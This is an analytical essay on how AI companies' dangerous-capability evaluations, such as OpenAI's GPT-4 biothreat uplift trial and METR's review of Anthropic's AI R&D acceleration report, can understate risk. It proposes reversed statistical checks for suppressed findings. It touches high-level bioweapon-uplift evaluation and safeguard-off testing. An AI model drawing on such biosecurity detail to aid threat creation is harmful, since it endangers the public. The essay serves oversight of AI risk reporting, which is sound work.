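The preservative explanation fits the odd pattern across doses, but it is hard to see why the delay would affect only one region. In EFSA's *Statement on the available outcomes of the human health assessment* (2019), all but one of the experts who reviewed the study accepted 0.3 mg, the lowest dose, as harmful after considering the cerebellum reanalysis, despite the failed control and the study's other limitations. The study had six pups of each sex per dose, so the data cannot exclude an artefact. EFSA also relied on studies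 of children and unresolved concerns about DNA damage when it concluded that chlorpyrifos did not meet the criteria for approval.

### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

AI developers face similar choices when they analyse uplift trials. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) is an early example, with enough published detail for outsiders to criticise it.

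The study had 100 participants: 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each cohort access to GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half access to the internet only, making four groups of 25. The experts with model access used a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. Each participant had up to five hours for five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks, and expert graders scored the answers without knowing who had used the model.

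On a 10-point accuracy scale, GPT-4 raised the average score by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Completeness, or how much of the necessary detail an answer included, rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. The study found no clear improvement in innovation, time taken or how difficult participants found the tasks. None of the differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

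OpenAI tested each measure, task and cohort separately with one-sided t tests, which look only for improvement and so detect it more easily than two-sided tests, and then applied the Bonferroni correction. In a footnote, it added that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and so had not corrected for multiple tests. The footnote gives no p-value and does not specify the cohort, though the experts' gain was much larger.

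### What the correction cost

The smallest difference a trial can reliably detect depends on the number of people per group (n), the significance threshold and the power. Measured in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely scores vary between people, it is approximately:

d = (z for the threshold + z for the power) × √(2/n)

For a one-sided threshold of 0.05 and 80% power, the z values from the normal distribution are 1.645 and 0.842. With 25 people per group, the smallest detectable difference is the sum of these values times √(2/25), or about 0.7 standard deviations. At that size, the average person with GPT-4 would score higher than about 76% of people without it.

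OpenAI did not give the number of tests it used, so this calculation assumes 50, from five measures, five tasks and two cohorts. Dividing 0.05 by 50 lowers the significance threshold to 0.001 and raises the first z value to 3.090. The smallest detectable difference becomes about 1.1 standard deviations, which would put the average person with GPT-4 above 87% of those without it. The table shows how the loss of sensitivity grows with the number of tests.

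| Tests corrected for | Threshold | Smallest difference detectable with 25 per group (80% power) | Power to detect 0.7 standard deviations with 25 per group | People per group needed to detect 0.5 standard deviations (80% power) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 80% | 50 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 56% | 81 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.97 | 46% | 94 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 1.11 | 27% | 124 |

OpenAI had a reason to correct for multiple comparisons, because 50 independent, uncorrected tests of a useless model at the 5% significance level would have a 92% chance of giving at least one false positive. But OpenAI did not need 50 tests to find out whether GPT-4 helps people give more accurate answers.

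Testing each task separately can make a real effect harder to detect, as an invented example shows. Suppose GPT-4 raises scores on all five tasks by half a standard deviation, and scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.3. If each task is tested at the 0.001 threshold, each has about a 9% chance of a significant result, and the chance that at least one of the five is significant is under 40%. A single test of each person's average accuracy, at the 0.05 threshold, would detect the same effect about 85% of the time. Averaging works here because the benefit is spread across all the tasks. If GPT-4 had helped with only one, averaging would have diluted the benefit, much as averaging across brain regions can hide damage to one of them.

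The Bonferroni correction is also stricter than necessary when tests are correlated, as they are when the same people do all the tasks. The correlation matters less than the number of tests, at least when there are two tests. In simulations for a COVID-19 treatment trial, *Type I error control and interim monitoring for co-primary hypotheses* found that a method that accounts for the correlation between two tests needed 11.1% fewer participants than Bonferroni when the correlation was 0.95 and 4.5% fewer when it was 0.71. *Methods to adjust for multiple comparisons* recommends Bonferroni for planning the size of trials with correlated outcomes because it is simple and performs acceptably up to a correlation of 0.6.

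### Marcus's critique

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI had misanalysed its data in a way that understated the risk. He said the Bonferroni correction is meant for researchers who run many tests without a clear hypothesis and then report whichever one succeeds. In his view, this study needed only one uncorrected test because it had an obvious hypothesis from the start, that using a language model makes people more accurate. He described the result as the opposite of p-hacking and thought it was probably inadvertent.

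His main point is sound. A smaller problem is that anyone who chooses total accuracy after seeing that it is significant is also selecting an analysis by its result. The choice is easy to defend because accuracy was the study's most prominent measure, but testing two cohorts would still justify a threshold of 0.025. Without a p-value, readers cannot tell whether the experts' gain would have met that threshold. Marcus recommended a larger follow-up with a single preregistered test, which would avoid the problem.

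He also noted that on each of the five tasks, more experts with GPT-4 than without it reached a high score. Five coin tosses all come up tails only once in 32 tries, so he regarded this as significant "even by that crude measure". But coin tosses are independent, and the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If chance had put a few of the better researchers in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to lead on every task. If one person's scores on any two tasks had a correlation of 0.5, and scores were roughly normal, the GPT-4 group would lead on all five about one time in six even if GPT-4 didn't help, so the result is much weaker evidence than the one-in-32 figure suggests.

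### Cutting scores at a threshold

OpenAI set the high score in that argument at 8 out of 10 because it thought scores near 10 were worrying too. It compared how many people in each group scored at least 8 on each task. More people with GPT-4 did so on almost every task, but none of the differences was significant.

Converting a scale into "pass" and "fail" discards information, since with a cut-off of 8, a 7.9 counts the same as a 2. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, explain that splitting data at the median reduces power as much as discarding a third of the data. The loss is larger when few people reach the cut-off. On the formulation task, five of 50 experts scored at least 8, one of 25 without GPT-4 and four of 25 with it. If scores are roughly normal, a cut-off that only 10% of people reach discards about two-thirds of the information, so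 50 experts provide about as much evidence as 17 would if their full scores were used.

Marcus pointed out that this was a fourfold difference, but he singled out this task after seeing the results, and the difference is not significant (one-sided p = 0.17, Fisher's exact test). The data are not good evidence that GPT-4 quadruples the number of dangerous experts, or that it has no effect on that number.

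A cut-off can still be worth reporting. If only nearly complete answers are dangerous, a model that raises many people's scores from 2 to 4 matters less than one that raises a few people's scores from 7 to 9, and an average cannot show which of these happened. OpenAI reported both analyses and tried other cut-offs, with similar results at 7. A developer that published only the cut-off analysis, or chose the cut-off after seeing the scores, would deserve more suspicion.

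The accuracy scale gave participants who missed a basic step no points for the more advanced steps that depended on it. Walsh objected that someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right would score about the same as someone who found nothing. The rule is realistic, because an early failure would stop a real attempt, but it can hide the kind of partial progress that Hong and colleagues found in their later laboratory trial.

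### What OpenAI disclosed and what readers took from it

OpenAI published the average gains and included the footnote on which much of the criticism relies, which it would probably have left out if it had been determined to hide the effect. It acknowledged that its sample could detect only very large effects, and said it kept the sample small partly to limit how many people learned dangerous information. It also wrote that false negatives may be much worse than false positives in tests of model risk, an argument that later proposals for more lenient corrections have used.

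The phrase "at most a mild uplift" was still stronger than the data allowed. If the footnote refers to the experts, their gain of 0.88 points was at least 1.68 standard errors, the minimum for significance in a one-sided test of this size. The standard error was then at most about 0.52 points, and the 95% confidence interval could have extended to a gain of about 1.9 points out of 10. OpenAI acknowledged that it did not know how large a gain would be dangerous, so it had no basis for calling a gain that large mild.

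Some readers dropped the qualifications. A forum post titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs* acknowledged the small sample but concluded that the models had no strong effect. Its author later added a note about Marcus's criticism. A newsletter ran the headline *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*. GPT-4 may really have given little help, and the model is now obsolete. A later trial by Zhang and colleagues found that newer models greatly improved novices' answers to biology questions.

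### Generous baselines

The comparison group also affects how large an uplift can appear. In OpenAI's study, this group could use the whole internet and its own knowledge, which is the right comparison for measuring uplift. But the researchers found step-by-step protocols for dangerous pathogens easier to find online than they had expected, and the students turned out to be more educated and experienced than intended. A strong comparison group leaves less room for a model to help, and the gap might have been larger among people who are worse at searching scientific literature.

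GPT-4 looks more useful when students who had it are compared with experts who did not, because the two groups scored about the same on the magnification and formulation tasks. OpenAI warned against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the two groups because its students were not typical undergraduates. Still, a policymaker concerned with how many people can perform at expert level would want to see this comparison as well as the official one.

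Participants in the GPT-4 groups could also choose not to use the model, and a few didn't use it. If a fifth of a group never used it, a gain of 1.1 points among those who did would average out to 0.88 across the whole group. OpenAI argued that optional use was realistic because a real attacker might also underestimate a chatbot. Counting the non-users is reasonable for predicting the average attacker's success, but it understates how much the model can help an attacker who uses it fully.

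A baseline can also change over time. Suppose a developer compares each new model only with its predecessor, using 175 people per group, and each release raises the success rate on a dangerous task by 3 percentage points, starting from 10%. Each comparison would have at most about a 14% chance of a significant result. After five releases the success rate would be 25%, but more likely than not, none of the five comparisons would have found a significant difference.

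## Results and tests left out of safety reports

Critics of the chlorpyrifos and GPT-4 studies had raw data or published details to examine, which they lack when a developer leaves a result out altogether. The 5% benchmark that researchers used to find missing results in ecology and economics also does not apply to tests of AI capabilities. Outsiders have learned about omissions by AI companies mostly by comparing published reports with a checklist or with a company's earlier statements. In one case, an outside evaluator also saw the internal data.

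### Strong scores and no stated limit

AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks how AI companies handle safety, reviewed the test reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2025. The review, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, objected that the companies usually did not explain how they got from their published scores, which often looked strong, to the conclusion that the models were not too dangerous.

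OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave results from four biology tests. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as nearing saturation, meaning that scores were almost too high to show further improvement. On the other three, o3 matched or beat human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but had not reached that point. OpenAI may have been right, but it did not say what result would have changed its conclusion, so readers could not tell how close o3 had come to that point.

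Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison, so readers could learn little from them. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, looked up the human scores. Gemini had beaten human experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, though on one test the experts had taken a harder version. Even so, the results now seemed to be a reason for concern, or at least for an explanation.

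AI Lab Watch's review accepted that DeepMind's scores on hacking tests were low enough to suggest that its models were not dangerous in that area. The review's examples of weak elicitation are a less reliable guide to the industry, because its author acknowledged choosing them for effect.

### What the STREAM audit counted

Reed and his co-authors used a reporting standard they had helped write. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out what a company should disclose about a chemical or biological benchmark so that outsiders can interpret the result. The checklist has 28 items, some of which are alternatives, depending on whether people or software grade the test. Each item earns a full point, half a point or nothing.

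The audit covered the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025 and among the most detailed of their time. Of its 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met in one or more reports, and seven were not met in any. Eight of the 16 were fully met for at least one test. Individual tests met far fewer criteria than the three reports did together. The best-documented test in the Claude report met at least part of 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the best-documented test in the Gemini report did so for 5 of 19.

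The seven unmet criteria included an example question, full details of elicitation, and the conditions under which the company would have reached a different conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, and OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally, but neither explained how different results would have combined into a higher risk rating.

The need for secrecy cannot easily explain all of the gaps. All three companies used a version of the same virology test. Google published confidence intervals but no expert scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. If one company can safely disclose a detail, its competitors probably can too. Oversights and haste are more likely explanations here than concealment, because the missing details did not consistently favour the companies.

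The virology test also shows how a missing detail can hide progress. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. A reader of that result would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio, the organisation that built the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had published its report before SecureBio recommended the harder version.

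The audit did not cover human uplift trials or attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. Its authors thought reporting had been improving. The 28-item checklist does not require companies to list every test they planned or ran, so a company could earn full marks on five tests without mentioning a sixth.

### Scores before and after safeguards

A company can test a model before or after adding safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. The research organisation FAR.AI argues in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should publish both sets of results. The earlier results show what the model could do if somebody got past the safeguards, and the later ones show whether the safeguards work.

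Neither score can replace the other. The earlier hypothetical model, which could answer 60% of dangerous questions but refused four out of five, scored 12%. A much weaker model that refused nothing and knew 12% of the answers would get the same score. The two would be equally useful to someone who simply asked, but the first would be far more dangerous if it were stolen or released in a form that users can retrain.

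FAR.AI measured both ability and compliance in four models from 2024. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. When FAR.AI rewrote the questions as dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it had answered only 45% of the questions correctly, a difference from o1 that is not visible from the compliance rates alone. FAR.AI called its cut-offs for risk arbitrary and had no access to models without safeguards, so this was a demonstration and not a safety assessment.

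Companies' reporting practices varied at the time. OpenAI had published results for o1 from both before and after safeguards were added. Anthropic had published results only from "low-refusal" versions of its models, without defining the term, and Google had published results for Gemini 1.5 only from after safeguards were added. Meta had written one sentence about its tests of Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation of its R1 model.

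Companies have a fair reason to test the finished product, because customers will use that version, but safeguards do not cover every use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported one large exception in 2026.

### Replacing a test that a model has passed

Companies often respond to a worrying score by writing a harder test. A 2024 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes this pattern in biology. Models did well on general biology questions, so the UK's AI Safety Institute commissioned questions that people could not answer with a web search. Models then matched doctoral students on those questions, and testing moved to fixing faulty laboratory protocols, where models still fell well short of researchers. The next step was to find out whether AI could coach novices in a real laboratory. At each stage, a model that failed was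 probably safe, but one that succeeded could still be harmless because the real task was harder than the test.

This reasoning is sound. Suppose 95% of dangerous models would pass an easy knowledge test, and so would 60% of harmless ones. An observer who starts with a 50% estimate that a model is dangerous should lower it to 11% if the model fails, but raise it only to 61% if the model passes. The easy test can clear weaker models that fail it, but a model that passes needs a harder test.

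But the pass is still some evidence, and several passes are stronger evidence. If a model passes three such tests and fails a fourth, the observer's estimate should be about 33%, assuming the tests are independent. If the company drops each test once the model passes it and reports only the fourth, readers' estimate will be 11%. The gap would be smaller if the tests were related, but readers need the earlier results to judge it. Replacing a test is justified when the company reports the old score alongside the new one and explains what the old test could no longer show.

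Continuing to use a saturated test can also mislead readers. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that it considered one set of biology tests saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. According to AI Lab Watch, the company did not repeat this warning when it reported on Claude 4 and wrote only that the models were below the threshold.

Changing the threshold has a similar effect. The Next Web reported that by August 2026 Anthropic had rewritten its threshold for help with novel weapons, from AI that could "significantly help" threat actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might give relevant threat actors significant uplift, but concluded that they did not meet the new threshold. The old wording may have been too vague to be useful. Outsiders can at least compare the two versions of a public policy, which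 they can't do when a company quietly drops a test.

The 2024 post proposed agreeing in advance on a test hard enough that a pass would justify costly action. Novices would get $50,000 and about three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them using AI, and would have to buy their own equipment. The later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues came closer to this than any earlier test, though it gave participants a laboratory. The proposal does not settle what counts as a pass, and experts might disagree about whether a 5% success rate is alarming.

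### METR's check on Anthropic

As benchmarks become less informative, companies rely more on internal evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with AI automating research. Anthropic had concluded, partly from a survey of how its staff used the model, that the risk of catastrophe from this was very low. METR objected that the survey was small, that its questions were coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

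Anthropic's next report, in August, raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and acknowledged signs that AI was speeding up research, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company publicly called the speed-up significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor mattered because of a threshold in Anthropic's own policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in METR's assessment of Anthropic.

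The private version of the August report was less definite. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Anthropic left that possibility out of the public version. From the report's figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was accurate as a description of the central estimate, but it would have been equally accurate for a speed-up of 1.2.

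METR learned this because, from mid-August to late October 2026, Anthropic gave it internal training data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR judged the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

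Most of METR's team concluded that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. They would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is a composite of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. On the public evidence alone, the acceleration could be small.

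METR's confidence depended on material that readers cannot see. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took this to mean that the unpublished case was stronger than the published one. METR noted more cautiously that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

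Leaving out unreleased models also affects how fast progress appears to be. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old rate. That argument is much harder to defend when internal models are included.

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. On 10 November, five days after METR published, it amended the filing to state that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows either reason. Anthropic may have changed its mind as new data arrived, so the declaration does not prove that the August wording was misleading when the company wrote it.

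### Good reasons to withhold, and why they look like bias

Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Besides the information hazards of weapons tests, a description of security measures could help a thief, and research methods could help competitors go faster. Keeping those methods secret serves safety if faster competitors would make AI development more dangerous, but it also protects the company's commercial interests.

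These grounds for secrecy apply more often to bad news than to good news. Details of a test that a model failed are rarely hazardous, while details of one where it gave real help with a weapon often are. A competitor would gain little from evidence of no acceleration but a lot from evidence of what caused a doubling in speed. A company that applied these grounds honestly would therefore still publish more detail about its null results than about its alarming ones. Outsiders would see the same pattern if the company were hiding bad news.

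Readers can see when a report has been redacted, but they do not know to ask about evidence it never mentions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report contained no redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on, but relied substantially on nonpublic evidence. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

An outside reviewer with full access can judge a company's reasons for withholding information without making that information public. For a pilot report on risks from its models, Anthropic (2025) gave METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. Reed's team also accepted a third party's word in its audit when a company withheld details for security reasons.

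However, if a company grants such access but can veto the resulting review, the public will see only the reviews it allowed. Anthropic had a veto over a lighter METR review in October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers reported that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. For the November assessment, METR was at least able to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

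A committee of the UK House of Commons asked for the full METR report, and on 4 December 2026 White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work hard for others to verify, calling this "a trade-off". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December. Confidential disclosure would meet most of the objection about competitors, though the report could still leak. A second refusal would make the commercial explanation less convincing but would not prove bias.

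### What a list of planned tests would add

If a company published a list of tests before running them, readers would know how many results to expect. Without a list, five published results that found nothing would look the same whether the company ran five tests or ten. Suppose a model is dangerous and each test has an independent, even chance of revealing it. If the company ran five tests, all five would find nothing only 3% of the time. If it ran ten, at least five would find nothing 62% of the time, and it could publish only those. An observer who started with a 50% estimate of danger, and who assumed that a harmless model never triggers a test, should lower that estimate to 3% in the first case but only to 38% in the second.

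For each test, the list would need to include the result that would change the company's conclusion, whether safeguards would be on, and the number of attempts allowed per task. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it with several attempts allowed and got about 0.72, according to AI Lab Watch. Anthropic had once planned to give its models ten attempts on such tasks and count any success as a pass, but later reported results from a single attempt. Allowing one attempt or several can be reasonable, but a company that decides after seeing the scores can pick whichever gives the result it prefers.

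After testing, the company would mark each entry as completed, abandoned, replaced or withheld, and give a reason. It could list a sensitive test under a label such as "biology 7" and give the details to an outside evaluator. Readers could then distinguish tests the company never ran from tests whose results it withheld. New models raise questions nobody anticipated, so the company would also need to add tests midway and date each addition.

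Even with the list, a company could try out tests privately and then plan only those it expected to be reassuring. Preregistration, which a later section covers, has the same weakness. An evaluator with the kind of access METR had could look for such trial runs in the company's computing records.

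## Statistical checks turned around to look for suppressed findings

Unless a developer lists its planned tests, outsiders have only the results it chose to publish. Statisticians have long searched published results for signs of missing ones, but nearly all their tools look for exaggerated findings, so a developer that hid every alarming result would pass easily. Most of these tools can be reversed to look for suppressed findings, but they need more numbers than developers usually publish, and some cannot distinguish a biased report from an honest report about a harmless model.

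### Why the standard tools miss hidden harms

Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons introduced the p-curve, the distribution of reported significant p-values across a set of tests, as a check on research. If no effect is real, these values spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so a fifth of them fall below 0.01. If the effects are real and each test has 80% power, about three-quarters do. A pile-up just under 0.05 suggests p-hacking. *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure* (Morey and Davis-Stober, 2025) explains that users first discard every result above 0.05, because researchers may have hidden an unknown number of null results. A developer with a model to release has a reason to hide significant results instead. If its report contains only twelve null results, a p-curve analyst discards them all and has no data left.

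Statisticians also disagree about how well the p-curve works for its original purpose. Morey and Davis-Stober advise against using it. In one of their examples, three studies with z statistics of 4, 3.4 and 1.964 together count as evidence of a real effect (p = 0.048), but rounding the last one to 1.96 raises the p-value to 0.198. Simonsohn (2025), in *P-curve works in practice*, replied that such cases are very unlikely. A study with 35% power has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of a p-value between 0.04988 and 0.05, and the p-curve software shows users how the conclusion changes when they drop the highest values. Another criticism is that the method overestimates power when studies differ. According to Replication Index's *is z curve just another p curve* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, the p-curve predicted that 91% of a well-known set of psychology replications would succeed, but 36% did.

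Other tests look for bunching just below 0.05. The simplest is the binomial test, which compares the number of p-values between 0.045 and 0.05 with the number between 0.04 and 0.045. *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, 2024) simulated sets of 5,000 p-values in which no effect was real and half of the researchers p-hacked. When the p-hackers tried different control variables until a p-value fell below 0.05, the binomial test detected them 7.8% of the time, slightly above its 5% false-alarm rate. The best test, which combined several features of the curve's shape, detected them 70% of the time. When the p-hackers instead ran every version of the analysis and reported the lowest p-value, no test detected them more than 5% of the time.

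Omission was much easier to detect. When journals were also ten times as likely to publish significant results as nonsignificant ones, a test for a sudden drop at 0.05 succeeded at least 95% of the time for both kinds of p-hacker. A developer that omits significant results would create a sudden rise at 0.05 instead, but detecting it would also take a very large collection of p-values.

Reviewers who combine many studies of one question often draw a funnel plot, which shows each study's estimated effect against its precision. Large studies cluster near the true effect and small ones scatter widely on both sides, forming a funnel. If authors have left small null studies unpublished, one lower corner of the funnel is empty. If they have instead left out small studies that found harm, the gap is in the opposite corner. The plot is hard to read with fewer than about ten studies of the same effect,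 and few AI models get more than one or two uplift trials before a newer model replaces them.

The excess-significance test compares the number of significant results with the number that the studies' power predicts. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, credits it to Ioannidis and Trikalinos. Ten studies with 30% power each should produce about three significant results, and nine or more would occur about once in 7,000 tries. Analysts normally look only for an excess, so a safety report with no significant results always passes.

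In medicine, selective reporting of side effects favours null results. Replication Index's *The Irony of Testing for Bias with the Same Tools That Created It* (2026) states the usual view: "Selective reporting favors significant results; it does not run the other way." That may be true of the main findings of psychology experiments. Kicinski and colleagues (2015), in *Publication bias in meta-analyses from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews*, studied 1,106 meta-analyses that compared a treatment with a placebo or no treatment. Results that favoured the treatment's efficacy were 27% more likely to be included than other results. Safety results showing no evidence of adverse effects were 78% more likely to be included than results showing them. These figures come from a statistical model of selection, not a count of missing trials, but they suggest that authors and journals select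 more strongly on harms than on benefits. Medical statisticians call the pattern for harms inverse publication bias, the subject of *Assessment of inverse publication bias in safety outcomes*.

### Too few low p-values

The 5% benchmark that revealed missing balance tests assumes no real effect, but it can still serve as a minimum when the true effect is unknown. An ordinary two-sided test is significant 5% of the time if the model gives no help, and more often if it does. Honestly reported tests should therefore be significant at least 5% of the time on average, whether or not the model helps. As with balance tests, low power cannot explain a lower rate.

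The drawback is that this check needs many tests. If a developer reports n independent tests, the chance that none is significant is at most 0.95^n. For 20 tests that is 36%. It drops below 5% only at 59 tests, far more than most reports contain. If the developer corrects for multiple testing and uses a threshold of 0.001, the check needs 2,995 tests.

Exact p-values make the check more sensitive. Elliott and colleagues showed in earlier work that, for most common tests, the p-curve of honestly reported results never rises from left to right, whatever the mix of real and absent effects. On average, at least 10% of honestly reported p-values should therefore fall below 0.10, at least 20% below 0.20, and at least half below 0.50. A set of 29 independent p-values with none below 0.10 is suspicious, as is a set of 14 with none below 0.20. Even five p-values of 0.55, 0.62, 0.71, 0.84 and 0.93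 are slightly odd, because the chance that five independent, honestly reported p-values all exceed 0.50 is at most 1 in 32.

The check can give a false alarm in several ways. Exact tests on small counts are significant less often than their threshold implies, only about 1.2% of the time in the earlier example with twenty people per group. At that rate, 59 tests would all be nonsignificant about half the time, and a complete absence of significant results would become suspicious only after about 250 tests. Such tests also often give a p-value of exactly 1, for instance when nobody in either group succeeds.

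Related tests have a similar effect. If 60 tests really consist of 12 groups of five near-duplicates, the chance that none is significant is about 54%, compared with about 5% if all 60 were independent. One-sided tests for improvement can also give fewer than 5% significant results if the model makes people perform slightly worse, as unhelpful advice might. The checker has to choose the cut-off before seeing the numbers, because choosing it afterwards is p-hacking.

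### Too few significant results for the power of the tests

Analysts can run the excess-significance test in reverse by looking for a deficit. Suppose an independent trial finds that people with a certain model score half a standard deviation higher on a dangerous planning task. The developer reports ten separate trials of its own on similar tasks, each with 40 people per group. Each trial has about 60% power to detect an effect of that size, so about six should be significant. The chance of one or none is:

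0.4^10 + 10 × 0.6 × 0.4^9 = 0.0017

If the developer reports one significant result out of ten, either something is missing or the effect in its trials was smaller than the independent estimate, and the calculation cannot show which. If the model gives no help, one or no significant results would occur 91% of the time. The developer's report is therefore over 500 times as likely if the model gives no help as it is if the model has the assumed effect and the developer reported everything. The independent estimate is the only evidence that the model does help, so the check is no more reliable than that estimate.

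Small errors in the estimate matter. If the true effect is a quarter of a standard deviation instead of half, each trial's power drops to 20%, and the chance of at most one significant result is 38%. If the model has the full effect on five of the ten tasks and none on the others, that chance is 7%. This is quite plausible, since a model may help people grow cells but not assemble DNA. The tests in *Detecting publication selection bias through excess statistical significance* account for such variation by calculating the expected number of significant results from each study's standard error and estimates of how much the true effect varies between studies. But estimating that variation requires many studies.

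Replication Index's *Power Failure* (2026) explains that in the ordinary version of the test, which looks for too many significant results, analysts who overestimate power may miss bias, and those who underestimate it may see bias that isn't there. When analysts look instead for too few significant results, overestimating power creates the false alarm. Outside estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, because a trial that finds a large effect gets more attention. A critic who applies the most alarming published estimate to a developer's trials will often accuse an honest company of suppressing findings.

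A good estimate would come from the same model, the same kind of task and similar users. Zhang and colleagues' large gains on computer-based problems would be a poor guide to laboratory trials, where novices struggle with the practical work. Even with a good estimate, one developer will rarely have ten trials. Ioannidis and Trikalinos suggested in *Significance-chasing bias* that the original test might work best across many meta-analyses with shared characteristics, because individual research questions have so few studies. Similarly, pooling all published uplift trials in a field such as biology could reveal a deficit across the industry, but not which company caused it.

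### Null results that are too close to significance

A third check uses only the null results themselves. If there is no real effect, nonsignificant p-values should spread evenly between 0.05 and 1. If there is a real effect that the tests were too small to detect, more of them should fall near 0.05. Hartgerink, Wicherts and van Assen (2017), in *Too Good to be False*, adapted a method for combining p-values that the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1925. It is unrelated to Fisher's exact test for small counts. The first step stretches the range from 0.05 to 1 so that it runs from 0 to 1:

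p* = (p − 0.05) / 0.95

The second step is to take the natural logarithm of each rescaled value, add up the logarithms and multiply the sum by −2. If every effect is zero, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per test, so each test contributes 2 on average.

Suppose a developer reports five independent comparisons, with p-values of 0.06, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.20, and concludes that none found significant uplift.

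| Reported p | Rescaled p* | −2 ln p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.0105 | 9.11 |
| 0.08 | 0.0316 | 6.91 |
| 0.12 | 0.0737 | 5.22 |
| 0.15 | 0.1053 | 4.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.1579 | 3.69 |
| Total | | 29.43 |

With five tests, the expected total is 10. A total of 29.43 or more on 10 degrees of freedom has a probability of about 0.001, so at least one of the five null results is very probably a false negative. Replacing the 0.06 with 0.50 would still give a combined p-value of 0.016, so the conclusion does not depend on that result alone. P-values of 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 would give a total of only 6.3 and a combined p-value of 0.79, which is no evidence of a missed effect.

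A developer that applies a stricter threshold gets more null results, and the formula has to use the same threshold. For a threshold of 0.001, p* is (p − 0.001) / 0.999. The developer would then classify a result with an uncorrected p-value of 0.01 as null, and that result would add 9.4 to the total, more than the result with a p-value of 0.06 adds in the table.

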